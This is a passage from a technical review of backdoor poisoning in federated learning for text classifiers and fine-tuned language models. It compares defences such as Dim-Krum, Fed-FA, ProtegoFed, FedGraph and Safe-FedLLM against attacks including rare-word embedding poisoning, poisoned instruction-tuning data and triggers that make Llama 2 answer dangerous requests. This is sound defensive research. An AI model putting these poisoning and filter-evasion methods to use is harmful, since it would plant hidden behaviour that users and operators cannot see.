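where $P_A$ is the chance of error over the whole set and $D$ is the backdoor's total squared shift.

Parameters that the backdoor doesn't change increase the first sum but not $D$, so they only add noise to the comparison. The text classifier tested stores 25,000 words as vectors of 300 numbers each, for a total of 7.5 million parameters. If an attacker changes one word's vector, with $r=3$ for each of its 300 numbers and the same $\sigma$ everywhere, the bound over all 7.5 million parameters is 4.1, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound over the 300 changed parameters is 0.002.

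A backdoor with a small $r$ can still be detected if it shifts enough parameters. With $r=0.1$ on each of a million parameters, the bound is 0.04. Detection is hard when the shift is confined to a small part of a large model.

The normal distribution describes word vectors poorly, though. Most honest clients send exactly zero for a rare word, and the few who use it send a nonzero change. The bound also assumes that parameters are independent, which is false in a neural network, and that all honest clients share the same distribution, which excludes non-IID data. It compares the poisoned update with a single honest one, but a server has to rank it among all of them without knowing the honest mean. Zhang, Su and Sun offer the normal case as an illustration and note that their aggregation rule does not depend on it.

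### Measuring relative strength on images and text

Zhang, Su and Sun simulated training in which they knew which client was malicious. They measured relative backdoor strength and the ratio of the malicious client's Krum score (its summed distance to its nearest neighbours) to the median client's score. A ratio above 1 means that the malicious update is farther from its nearest neighbours than the median client's update is.

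The image experiments used a small convolutional network trained on MNIST digits and averaged results over three attacks: a patch, a "directional" backdoor and label flipping. The text experiments used a rare trigger word against a convolutional text classifier and averaged results over four datasets.

With all parameters included, the score ratio and relative strength were both lower for text than for images. The score ratio was far above 1 on images but below 1 on text, so the malicious text update looked more ordinary than the median update. Keeping only the parameters with the largest shifts raised the score ratio for text above 1 and increased its relative strength, but hardly changed relative strength on images.

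A poisoned update can be closer to an honest update, by Euclidean distance, than another honest update is. Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters and two honest updates differ by 0.01 on each, which puts them 0.316 apart. A malicious update differs from one of them by 0.1 on three parameters but by only 0.008 on the rest, perhaps because the client trained a little less on ordinary data. Its distance from that honest update is 0.306, even though it differs ten times as much as the other honest update does on those three parameters.

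These measurements support the idea of comparing fewer parameters, but they are weaker evidence about text in general. Zhang, Su and Sun assumed the same $\sigma$ for every parameter because estimates of it were unstable and an attacker could manipulate them. In practice, $\sigma$ is close to zero for a rare word's vector, which makes $r$ very large there. Judging by the layer sizes, the embedding layer, which holds the word vectors, also makes up almost nine-tenths of the text model's roughly 8.5 million parameters. The digit model has no such layer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of text from that of a large embedding layer.

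### How Dim-Krum works

Dim-Krum is a version of Multi-Krum that compares each pair of updates only where they differ most. With ten clients, a round goes as follows:

1. For every pair of clients $i$ and $j$, the server finds the set $T_{ij}$ of the $K$ parameters on which their updates differ most. $K$ is 0.1% of all parameters, or about 8,500 in the text classifier.
2. It averages the differences over that set:

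$$d_{ij}=\frac1K\sum_{l\in T_{ij}}\left|\Delta_{i,l}-\Delta_{j,l}\right| .$$

3. It adds up each client's distances to its five nearest neighbours, then adds 0.9 times the client's score from the previous round.
4. It finds the client with the lowest score and averages that client's update with those of its five nearest neighbours.
5. It adds noise to every parameter, except in the last round. The noise has a standard deviation of five times the spread among the six updates it kept.

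The server discards four clients in every round, so with one attacker it discards at least three of the nine honest clients, a false-positive rate of 33% or more. Like FLDetector, the memory in the third step depends on clients returning often, as they did in the tests.

The noise is a second defence against attackers the filter misses. Suppose the filter keeps six clients, one of them an attacker who changed a rare word's vector by $v$, and the other five sent no change. The average moves by $v/6$. The spread among the six values is about $0.37v$, so the noise has a standard deviation of about $1.9v$, eleven times the shift in the average. When all the kept clients send similar updates, the server adds almost no noise.

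### Tests on four text datasets

The main tests ran for 30 rounds on IID data with ten clients, one of them malicious. The datasets were SST-2 and IMDB (film reviews), Amazon (product reviews) and AgNews (news in four categories). Zhang, Su and Sun repeated each test ten times, with a different client as the attacker each time.

The experiments used four attacks. Embedding poisoning changes only the trigger word's vector. BadWord trains the whole model on examples containing a rare string such as "cf", and BadSent does the same with the sentence "I watched this 3d movie". HiddenKiller rewrites the text to follow a particular grammatical pattern, which serves as the trigger.

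The table gives the ASR averaged over the four datasets. Zhang, Su and Sun group Krum, Multi-Krum and the related rule Bulyan under "Krum".

| Aggregation rule | Embedding poisoning | BadWord | BadSent | HiddenKiller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99.4% | 99.2% | 100% | 78.8% | 94.4% |
| FoolsGold | 99.6% | 99.5% | 100% | 79.5% | 94.7% |
| RFA | 92.3% | 96.0% | 100% | 64.2% | 88.1% |
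| Median | 80.7% | 87.8% | 99.9% | 60.1% | 82.1% |
| CRFL | 46.3% | 60.1% | 86.3% | 52.1% | 61.2% |
| Krum | 11.5% | 64.2% | 97.5% | 41.6% | 53.7% |
| Dim-Krum | 13.2% | 15.3% | 22.2% | 22.9% | 18.4% |

Dim-Krum lowered average clean accuracy from 86.7% to 84.6%, with the largest loss, about four points, on IMDB. Its average ASR ranged from 3.2% on AgNews to 32.7% on SST-2, but ordinary classification errors explain much of that range. Clean accuracy on SST-2 was only 78%, so a binary classifier that ignored the trigger would still put roughly 22% of the other class's reviews in the target class. On AgNews, where accuracy was 90% and errors are spread over three wrong classes, the same calculation gives about 3%, so Dim-Krum may have removed the backdoors there completely.

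The theorem accounts for only part of the improvement. Against BadSent, the ASR was 99.9% when the server compared all parameters, which supports the selection step. But the ASR was also 64.2% without noise and 52.9% without memory. Comparing 1% of parameters instead of 0.1% raised the ASR from 22.2% to 48.1%. The results also varied with the choice of attacker, with a standard deviation of about 10 to 20 points, because the ASR was low when the filter caught the malicious client and high when it didn't.

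Dim-Krum was much weaker on non-IID data, as expected from the theorem, because honest updates are more spread out. With a fairly mild Dirichlet split ($\alpha=0.9$), the average ASR was 57.3% and clean accuracy fell to 78.3%. With IID data and four malicious clients, the ASR was 53.7%.

Zhang, Su and Sun also designed attacks that took the theorem into account. In one, the attacker left the trigger word's vector unchanged and trained the rest of the model. Others penalised the distance from a clean update or from a prediction based on the previous round, or capped the relative strength of each parameter. Dim-Krum held the ASR to between 13% and 18%, about the same as for attacks that weren't adapted. Zhang, Su and Sun suggest that the filter catches large changes while the noise overwhelms small ones.

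This is encouraging, but the adaptive attacks used only trigger words, although ordinary Krum had much more trouble stopping BadSent. Zhang, Su and Sun also don't report how well the restricted attacks did under plain averaging, so some may have been too weak to succeed even without a defence. No attacker behaved honestly at first to build up a low score in the server's memory.

### Embedding poisoning

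Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, developed the version of embedding poisoning for federated learning. The malicious client first trains normally. It then adds a rare string such as "cf" to its examples, labels them with the target class and trains only that string's vector $w$:

$$w\leftarrow w-\frac{1}{b}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\nabla_{w}\,\ell\big(f(x'_k;w),y^*\big),$$

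where $b$ is the number of examples in the batch. Honest clients almost never see the string, so their updates to $w$ are nearly zero. Averaging shrinks the attacker's change but nothing pushes it back, and later honest training leaves it in place. Neurotoxin has to estimate which parameters honest clients neglect, whereas here word frequency gives the answer. Clean accuracy doesn't suffer either, because ordinary inputs never use $w$.

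The rest of the model keeps changing, and the poisoned vector has to work with each new version. Yoo and Kwak address this with gradient ensembling, which trains the vector against several versions of the model at once, including shared models that the client received in earlier rounds. This raised the final ASR by 0.9 to 9.7 percentage points.

The experiments used DistilBERT, a small transformer, with 100 clients and ten per round. On 20Newsgroups, which has twenty topics, making 1% of clients malicious gave an ASR of 87% to 98%, depending on how the data was split. On SST-2, the ASR was 98% to 99% with 0.5% malicious clients, and still above 90% after 200 rounds with 0.1%. The experiments simulated the 0.1% share by having an attacker take part once every 100 rounds, so about two malicious updates were enough. However, this ASR was measured in the final round and could overstate the attack's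 success if the attacker had last taken part shortly before.

Several defences failed to stop the backdoor. Checking each model's clean accuracy did not detect it. Norm clipping, with a bound strict enough to help but loose enough not to hurt ordinary training, delayed the backdoor but barely changed the final ASR. Noise strong enough to damage the main task still left an ASR of about 75%. Clipping did, however, weaken an attack that trained the whole model on poisoned data, which supports Yoo and Kwak's explanation that changing only a few vectors keeps the update's norm small.

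The coordinate-wise median and Multi-Krum both stopped embedding poisoning when attackers made up a realistic share of clients. Multi-Krum reduced clean accuracy by about seven points. The median made aggregation four to five times slower, even though the server applied it only to the word vectors.

### What the median can and cannot erase

Most clients send zero for a rare word's vector, so the median should ignore a lone attacker's change to it. This is consistent with Yoo and Kwak's results, in which the backdoor became noticeably stronger only when 20% of clients were malicious. Random client selection may explain why. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and each round draws ten, at least half of the drawn clients are malicious about once every 40 rounds. In those rounds the median no longer protects the vector, and honest clients won't repair it afterwards.

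Yet Zhang, Su and Sun measured an attack success rate of 80.7% for embedding poisoning under median aggregation, with one malicious client in ten. *Fed-FA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same lead author, contradicts this figure. It used the same four attacks and the same datasets, again with one malicious client in ten.

| Attack, with the median as the aggregation rule | ASR in 2022 | ASR in 2023 |
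|---|---|---|
| Embedding poisoning | 80.7% | 12.7% |
| BadWord | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| BadSent | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| HiddenKiller | 60.1% | 53.0% |

Only the first row changed much. The later tests ran for 10 rounds instead of 30 and averaged over three networks, including the convolutional network from 2022. Averaging can't explain the gap, because even if the other two networks had an ASR of zero, the convolutional network's ASR could not have exceeded 38%.

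Neither paper explains the difference. Some triggers may have fallen outside the 25,000-word vocabulary in the 2022 paper. The software replaces such words with a shared placeholder, and every client trains the placeholder's vector, so the honest clients' values would not have been zero. Differences in how the two teams coded the attack could also explain the gap. The 2023 figure is more believable because it fits both the arithmetic and Yoo and Kwak's experiments.

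The other rows show that the median erases a change to a rare word's vector but doesn't stop every backdoor that uses a rare word. In BadWord, the attacker trains the whole model. The trigger word already has a vector, and the later layers can learn to respond to it even if it doesn't change. Honest clients send varied non-zero values for those layers, so one malicious value can move the median slightly in each round. BadSent doesn't need rare words. Testing the median against the attack that leaves the trigger word's vector unchanged would have isolated this effect, but Zhang, Su and Sun reported that attack only for Dim-Krum.

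Embedding poisoning is also a poor example of why text should be hard to defend. Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite it in their introduction as a backdoor that hardly shows in the parameters, but in their own results it was the easiest of the four attacks to stop. They attribute this to the conspicuous change in the trigger word's vector.

### Comparing the image and text results

Zhang, Su and Sun took their figures for image backdoors from Wan and Chen's *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation* (2021). The table below compares attack success rates (ASRs) when one client in ten is malicious. The text column is the average over all four datasets and attacks.

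| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 57.4% | 57.5% | 94.4% |
| Median | 40.3% | 33.3% | 82.1% |
| RFA | 62.2% | 52.8% | 88.1% |
| FoolsGold | 67.8% | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| Krum | 9.8% | 0.4% | 53.7% |

The ASR is higher on text for every rule, including FedAvg, which is not a defence. Krum lowered the ASR by 48 points on CIFAR-10 and by 41 on text, so much of the gap comes from stronger attacks on the text models rather than a failure to filter them.

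The image and text experiments differ in more than modality. Wan and Chen used ResNet-18 for both image datasets in the table, with a pattern of twelve red pixels as the trigger and half of each attacker's images poisoned. The text tests used a shallow convolutional network and three kinds of trigger: rare words, a sentence and a grammatical pattern. Both sets of experiments had ten clients, all taking part in every round, while Yoo and Kwak had 100 and drew ten each round. Wan and Chen's clients had non-IID data, which usually makes filtering harder, so this can't explain why the images looked easier to defend. Wan and Chen also counted triggered images that already belonged to the target class, which can add up to ten points to the ASR with ten classes, so correcting for this would widen the gap between images and text.

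The choice of trigger mattered at least as much as modality. Under Krum, attack success rates on text ranged from 11.5% for embedding poisoning to 97.5% for BadSent. In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, attack success rates on CIFAR-10 ranged from 46.6% to 100% under plain averaging. Both experiments used 10% malicious clients. A stronger image attack could have reversed the result of the comparison between modalities.

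Wan and Chen's own defence provides better evidence of a failure to transfer. Their server simulates attacks, then trains a small neural network to recognise malicious updates and give them little weight. With one attacker on CIFAR-10, this lowered the ASR from 57.4% to 6.8%. Zhang, Su and Sun trained the same kind of defence on simulated BadSent attacks, but BadSent still reached an ASR of 98.1%. Wan and Chen also tested their defence on IMDB reviews, but only against attacks on accuracy, so their paper has no text backdoor results to compare with the image ones.

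Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested both digits and text, which avoids comparing results from different authors. On MNIST, two malicious clients in ten reached an ASR of only 39.2% under FedAvg, and the median held even four to 10.8%, about the share of digits that belong to the target class anyway. On text, a single attacker using BadSent reached 98.3% under the median. However, MNIST is an unusually easy dataset. In Wan and Chen's tests, four attackers reached an ASR of 11.1% on MNIST and 90.2% on CIFAR-10 under the median, a difference about as large as the gap between digits and text in the first paper.

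Wan and Chen think the digit model gradually forgot the backdoor, whereas ResNet-18 had enough capacity to learn both tasks. If so, much of the apparent difference between modalities could come from model capacity.

### Later tests of Dim-Krum

The 2022 results showed that several standard rules could fail on text with one attacker in ten. Dim-Krum performed worse in the 2023 tests than it had originally, with an average ASR of 31.6% compared with 18.4%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used less noise, a multiple of 2 instead of 5, which probably accounts for some of the increase. Dim-Krum still did better than Multi-Krum (60.0%) and the median (61.3%).

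Their alternative, Fed-FA, keeps all the parameters but weights them by how much they matter. For each client, the server calculates

$$I=\sum_{k}H_k\,\delta_k^2 ,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the difference between the client's parameter $k$ and the average over clients, and $H_k$ measures how sharply the model's error responds to that parameter. The server keeps the six clients out of ten with the lowest scores. This score is meant to estimate how far a client's data differs from everyone else's, which is closer to what the server wants to know than raw distance is.

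The server can't calculate $H_k$ from the clients' data, so it estimates $H_k$ from four unlabelled texts per class, which it labels at random. Such a small sample contains few rare words, so the server redistributes the embedding layer's sensitivity among the words according to how much the clients changed each one.

Fed-FA had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 19.5% and a clean accuracy of 85.7%, both better than Dim-Krum's. Replacing the weighted score with plain Euclidean distance raised the ASR to 58.5%, and removing the redistribution raised it to 39.8%. The method assumes IID data, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well when the data is not IID.

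They also tested BERT, a pretrained transformer, on SST-2, and here Dim-Krum lost its lead over the older rule.

| Defence on BERT | BadWord | BadSent |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 96.7% | 96.0% |
| Median | 79.3% | 92.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.9% | 37.4% |
| Dim-Krum | 48.4% | 46.0% |
| Fed-FA | 9.1% | 27.1% |

Ordinary Multi-Krum, which compares all the parameters, was better against both attacks than comparing only the most different ones. This result comes from a single dataset, but it undermines the idea that a server should always select parameters this way on text. The benefit of selecting them seems to depend on the network, and Zhang, Su and Sun had tested only convolutional and recurrent networks.

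### Models that generate text

Almost all of this evidence comes from classifiers. Yoo and Kwak also attacked BART, a transformer they trained to write headlines for news articles. Three rare strings in an article made it produce a fixed false headline about Barack Obama. This attack needed more malicious clients than the attacks on classifiers did. The model reproduced the headline exactly in 63% of cases with 3% malicious clients, and in 85% with 5%. Yoo and Kwak did not report how any defence performed on this task.

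Next-word predictors have been a standard target since Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, but there are no results for the defences in this section on these models. Triggers for next-word predictors usually consist of several words that users type themselves, such as the opening of a sentence, so they resemble BadSent more than embedding poisoning. If the median behaves as it did on classifiers, it would offer little protection against them.

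### Cleaning the clients' text

Text gives a defender one advantage, because an inserted word or phrase is visible in the training data. In *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe text backdoors as a kind of memorisation of words, phrases or styles, and find that the memorisation grows stronger as these are repeated more often. Their work does not concern federated learning, but it suggests that an attacker who wants a strong backdoor has to repeat the trigger often enough for a frequency count to find it.

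Chen and Li (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, apply this idea on each client before training. Their software works in three stages:

1. It scores each text with the Flesch formula, which rates readability from the length of sentences and words, and removes texts that score far below the client's average. An example threshold is two standard deviations, which would remove about 2% of a clean dataset if the scores followed a normal distribution.
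2. It finds words that occur abnormally often, leaving aside common ones such as "the". It then randomly alters texts that contain them, mostly by substituting synonyms.
3. It finds sequences of words that occur abnormally often and removes the texts with the most of them, up to a default limit of 10% of the data.

The tests had ten clients, four of which took part in each round. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after all three stages. The style attack rewrites a text in a particular style, such as biblical language.

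| Dataset | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% → 8.9% | 99.1% → 33.1% | 81.7% → 48.0% |
| Sentiment140 | 99.9% → 26.0% | 96.5% → 41.6% | 79.9% → 50.3% |
| Product reviews | 91.0% → 9.9% | 100% → 8.8% | 79.2% → 40.0% |
| Yelp | 98.6% → 5.1% | 98.0% → 5.1% | 81.6% → 43.2% |
| AG News | 97.1% → 10.0% | 100% → 10.3% | 84.9% → 52.1% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than two points. The cleaning worked well against inserted words and sentences in reviews and news, less well against those in tweets, and poorly against style changes, which have no single word or phrase to count. Using more stages did not always help. On SST-2, the third stage alone lowered the inserted sentence's ASR to 18.8%, compared with 33.1% for all three.

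The cleaning happens before training, so the server never needs to see individual updates and the method works with secure aggregation. But it depends on the malicious client running the software. An attacker who has only slipped poisoned texts into someone's data can't prevent that, but one who controls the client, as in the usual threat model, can skip the cleaning or poison the word vector directly. Chen and Li also leave for later work any attacker who varies the wording to keep the trigger's frequency normal.

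## Fine-tuned language and vision-language models

A language model with seven billion parameters is too large for most clients to train or transmit in full. Clients therefore usually leave the pretrained model unchanged and train a small add-on. The server receives and averages only these add-ons, so a filter can inspect only them, unlike in the previous section.

### Adapters and prompts

The most common add-on is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Large Language Models*, describe alongside its alternatives. For a weight matrix $W$, the client learns two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and the layer computes

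$$h = Wx + BAx .$$

If $W$ is $d\times d$, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times d$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$. With $d=4096$ and $r=4$, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 32,768. Training normally starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the model at first behaves exactly like the pretrained one.

A filter compares the matrices $A$ and $B$ as if it were comparing the weight change $BA$. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves $BA$ the same, so two updates can be far apart even though the resulting models behave identically. Averaging the matrices separately can also give the wrong result. Suppose $d=r=1$, and one client sends $B=A=1$ while another sends $B=A=3$. Their changes are 1 and 9, which average 5, but the averaged matrices give $2\times2=4$.

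LoRA should also remove a problem that the median and the robust learning rate have with text. If clients train adapters only in the inner layers, the word embeddings stay frozen, so an attacker can't hide a backdoor in a rare word's embedding. Every word passes through the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$, so honest clients rarely send exact zeros.

Instead of an adapter, a client can learn a prompt, a short sequence of vectors placed before the input text. A prompt of 16 vectors with 512 numbers each has only 8,192 parameters.

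When a model writes free text, what the attack success rate (ASR) shows depends on the attack's target. A clean model almost never produces a fixed sentence with a malicious link, so the ASR for that target is close to zero without an attack. If the target is a kind of behaviour, a model may show it without any trigger. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor meant to make Llama 2 answer dangerous requests. Under plain averaging, the model answered 48% of them with a rare-string trigger and 44% without it. The trigger added little, and either the attack had weakened the model's refusals in general or they were already weak.

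### Poisoned examples on honest clients

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model on requests paired with suitable answers. These pairs often come from users or public collections, so an attacker can add poisoned ones without controlling any client. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied what happens when honest clients train on data containing poisoned pairs.

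In the main tests, ten clients with IID data tuned Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B with LoRA for 100 rounds. The data came from TriviaQA or SimpleQuestions, two collections of factual questions. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or rare strings such as "cf". With 10% of the training examples poisoned, the ASR was between 92.8% and 99.5%, and the ordinary word worked about as well as the rare strings. When the poisoned examples were spread evenly across all clients, poisoning 2% of the training examples was enough for an ASR above 70%.

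Zhao, Hu and Liu explain this by comparing the backdoor to a weak signal that many clients send at once. They first estimate its direction from the average updates of affected clients, which hold poisoned examples, and of clean clients:

$$\hat v=\frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}}-\bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}}-\bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}\rVert_2}.$$

The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio (BSNR) then divides the part of the combined update $\Delta$ that lies along this direction by the remainder:

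$$\text{BSNR}=\frac{\lVert(\Delta\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\Delta-(\Delta\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v\rVert_2^2}.$$

If $\hat v=(1,0)$ and the combined update is $(3,4)$, the BSNR is $9/16$, or about 0.56. Relative backdoor strength indicates how easily a filter could spot a poisoned update, while the BSNR indicates how much of the change to the model contributes to the backdoor. A server can't calculate the BSNR because the calculation requires identifying the affected clients.

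In the experiments, the BSNR rose quickly, peaked and then declined slowly. Once the model has learned the backdoor, poisoned examples produce little error and affected clients send nearly ordinary updates, so a filter that the operator switches on late would have little to remove.

The highest BSNR also grew with the share of affected clients up to about one half. It then fell even though the backdoor kept getting stronger, so a low BSNR does not guarantee safety. Zhao, Hu and Liu attribute the fall to the estimate of $\hat v$, which becomes unreliable when few clean clients remain.

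They then tested three defences: Krum; FreqFed, which clusters the low-frequency components of updates; and FoundationFL, which adds artificial updates made by the server before applying a rule such as the median. When fewer than half the clients were affected, Krum and FreqFed kept the ASR close to zero and lowered accuracy by only one or two points, but FoundationFL did not stop the backdoor. All three defences failed once most clients were affected.

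Krum worked on adapters without being redesigned for them, which is good evidence that filters can transfer to large language models. It worked even with four affected clients out of ten, although its original guarantee allows at most three. But the useful evidence comes from a narrow range of settings. Without any defence, the ASR exceeded 60% with four affected clients but was below 1% with one, which left almost nothing to stop. The data was also IID, and the attackers did not adapt their updates to evade the filters.

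Both filters failed when more than half of the clients carried the backdoor, because they treat the largest or densest group as honest. This failure has nothing to do with language. Such a majority is unlikely when an attacker has to take over clients one by one, but much more plausible when many organisations collect data from the same public source.

### ProtegoFed

If most clients hold some poisoned examples, removing clients is the wrong remedy, since most of each client's data is still good. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, have clients remove the examples instead. The method relies on the observation that a backdoor maps many different inputs to one output, which a network learns faster than ordinary answers. This leaves a recognisable pattern in the low frequencies of the gradients. Before training begins, the clients and the server go through these steps once:

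1. For each of its examples, the client calculates the gradient of the error with respect to matrix $B$ in the model's last layer. It converts the gradient into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform.
2. The client compresses these features to two dimensions and groups the examples with two clustering algorithms. It keeps the result with the better-separated groups, or treats all examples as clean if neither result separates them well.
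3. It sends the server the centre of its largest group, calculated from the uncompressed features.
4. The server clusters the centres, averages those in the largest cluster and sends this global centre back.
5. Each client adds the global centre to its own data as an extra point and clusters again. It keeps the examples that fall into the same group as the global centre and deletes the others.

The exchange with the server helps clients whose data is mostly poisoned. Such a client would mistake the poisoned group for the normal one in step 3, but the global centre corrects this in step 5. In one test, 60% of clients had data that was 70% poisoned, split between two attackers with different triggers and outputs. ProtegoFed found 98.8% of the poisoned examples, compared with 11.1% without the correction.

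The main tests used Vicuna-7B, four question-answering datasets and 25 clients, with 10% of each client's examples poisoned. The target output was a sentence inviting the user to click a malicious link. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the datasets. The two-part trigger requires words in two places. GraCeFul is an earlier gradient-clustering method that each client runs independently.

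| Defence | Rare strings | Inserted sentence | Two-part trigger | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 97.1% | 66.4% | 97.8% |
| Krum | 92.2% | 97.1% | 55.4% | 77.5% |
| Median | 96.9% | 97.1% | 58.6% | 55.9% |
| FreqFed | 97.6% | 98.6% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| GraCeFul | 20.5% | 10.2% | 16.1% | 33.6% |
| ProtegoFed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples. Judging by its reported scores, in the worst case about a quarter of the examples it deleted were clean, or roughly 3% of all the data. On unpoisoned data, it lowered accuracy by less than one point. It also handled the biblical style, which had largely defeated Chen and Li's word-counting method, because it examines how an example affects what the model learns rather than which words the example contains.

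ProtegoFed found only 36.9% of the poisoned examples when it used $A$ from the last layer instead of $B$. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the random starting values of $A$, but LoRA's formula suggests a simpler reason. If $G$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix, the gradient for $A$ is $B^{\top}G$. This is zero while $B$ is zero, and ProtegoFed runs its check before training has changed $B$ from its starting value of zero.

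The method assumes that all clients are honest. A malicious client can skip the cleaning and send the server a false centre. When Zhao and colleagues made 40% of clients malicious, the honest ones still found more than 99% of their poisoned examples, but the malicious updates raised the ASR to 40.3%. Adding FreqFed on the server brought it down to 0%. FreqFed alone had failed because the honest clients' data was poisoned too. The two defences therefore solve different problems, but FreqFed requires the server to read individual updates.

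ProtegoFed was also tested against an attack designed with knowledge of the defence, in which one trigger leads to four different outputs. It found only 62% of the poisoned examples, but the attack success rate was just 0.75% even without a defence. A stronger attack of this kind might still succeed.

### Malicious clients that send adapters

The older filters have done much worse when clients are malicious. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models of about seven billion parameters for 20 rounds with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. The honest clients' data was mildly non-IID ($\alpha=0.9$). One backdoor made the model answer in a negative tone. On Llama 2, its mean ASR across five kinds of trigger was 68% with plain averaging, 74% with FLAME and 72% with FreqFed.

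FLAME caught only 15.9% of malicious updates and discarded 49.5% of honest ones. With four malicious clients out of ten, this raises the malicious share of the remaining updates from 40% to about 53%. FreqFed caught 23.3% of malicious updates and discarded 51.7% of honest ones, which leads to nearly the same share.

Chen and colleagues think that malicious updates resemble one another because they serve the same goal, while honest updates scatter. A clustering filter may therefore build its trusted group around the attackers, much as three identical updates can make Krum choose wrongly. FoolsGold also relies on malicious updates being alike, so the pattern isn't peculiar to language models. Chen and colleagues' explanation doesn't fully account for why FreqFed worked for Zhao, Hu and Liu with the same share of affected clients. Zhao, Hu and Liu's clients had IID data and trained normally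 on a small share of poisoned examples, and neither team tested the other's setting.

The FedGraph defence represents clients as a network. The server connects two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8, then computes three numbers for each client: how many connections it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between other clients, and how close it is to all the others in the network. The server clusters the clients by these numbers and discards those outside the majority group.

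If four malicious clients send similar updates and six honest clients send updates unlike any others, each malicious client has three connections and each honest client has none. The honest clients form the majority group because they all have the same number of connections, even though their updates are scattered. FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates and discarded 2.3% of honest ones, and the ASR for the negative tone on Llama 2 was 0%. A lone attacker would also have no connections, so this mechanism offers no obvious way to detect one.

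The models' poor quality weakens this evidence. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Random guessing from Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary would score 32,000, but Chen and colleagues report 255,749 for plain averaging. FedGraph's 353 is far better but still very poor for a language model. Either the measurement is wrong or the fine-tuning severely damaged the models. The summary claim that FedGraph keeps the ASR below 10% is also too strong, since the ASR reached 21% in one of the tests with dangerous requests and 18% in a test where the trigger made the model refuse to answer.

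*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested more of the older rules on adapters. The attackers trained on harmful answers without a trigger, so the damage affected all inputs and wasn't a backdoor, but the server still had to recognise malicious LoRA updates. With 30% malicious clients and plain averaging, Llama 3.1 responded safely to 51.7% of harmful requests, down from 90.8% without attackers. Multi-Krum raised this to 60.2% and DnC to 60.0%, while the trimmed mean, FoolsGold and FLAME stayed between 51% and 54%.

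This was a hard test for rules that compare clients, because only three of the ten clients took part in each round. When three of ten clients are malicious, a random draw of three contains a malicious majority about 18% of the time, and Krum's guarantee doesn't hold with even one attacker among three.

Safe-FedLLM avoids comparing clients. Before training, the server simulates honest and malicious clients and fits a simple classifier to their changes in $B$:

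$$s=\sigma(a^{\top}\tilde x+c).$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the change in the first layer's $B$ matrices, rescaled to length 1. The values of $a$ and $c$ are learned, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability that the client is malicious. The server gives suspicious clients less weight. On the same data, the three versions of the method raised the share of safe responses to between 84% and 92%.

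These results depend on advance knowledge, because the simulated attackers used the same kinds of harmful data as the real ones. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that all clients must start LoRA from the same random seed and that each base model needs a new classifier. Wan and Chen's image defence also learned from simulated attacks, and it failed on text even when the simulation matched the attack. An operator would therefore have to retest such a classifier for every model and task.

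### Backdoors inherited from a foundation model

A backdoor can also enter before federated training starts, if the server uses a foundation model (a large pretrained model such as GPT-4) to generate artificial training data. *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024) assumes that an attacker can add instructions to the server's requests to the model, so that part of the generated data contains a trigger and the wrong label.

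The server trains an initial model on data generated by a foundation model and sends this initial model to the clients. The clients, none of which are malicious, fine-tune it on their own clean data, and the server combines their models by distillation, using the generated data again. The foundation model is used only to generate data, and the models the clients train are much smaller: ResNet-18 for images and DistilBERT for text.

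Li and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 and on AG News, the news-classification dataset from the previous section. The table below gives the attack success rate (ASR) for tests in which all ten clients took part in every round and used the same network.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, IID | AG News, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | AG News, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 76.1% | 92.1% | 71.0% |
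| Norm clipping | 72.4% | 71.3% | 71.1% | 66.8% |
| Clipping and noise | 80.2% | 40.3% | 69.3% | 38.8% |
| Krum | 93.4% | 75.2% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
| Pruning | 84.8% | 37.8% | 63.0% | 65.7% |

Krum had almost no effect on text and little on images. It screens for abnormal updates, and honest clients with clean data don't send any. This failure follows from how the backdoor enters, so it should occur with any modality.

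The other defences behaved differently on the two datasets. Clipping lowered the ASR by about 21 points on images but only 4 or 5 on text. Noise helped more on text than on images, but it also reduced clean accuracy by 9 to 18 points. Pruning worked better on text when the data was IID and better on images when it wasn't, so the distribution of the clients' data mattered as much as the modality.

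Without a defence, the ASR was higher on images than on text, the reverse of what Zhang, Su and Sun found when they compared published results. This comparison is fairer than theirs because the route of attack was the same for images and text. However, the trigger was a patch for images and an inserted sentence for text, and the networks and how non-IID the data were also differed. The result is still evidence against the idea that text models are always easier to backdoor.

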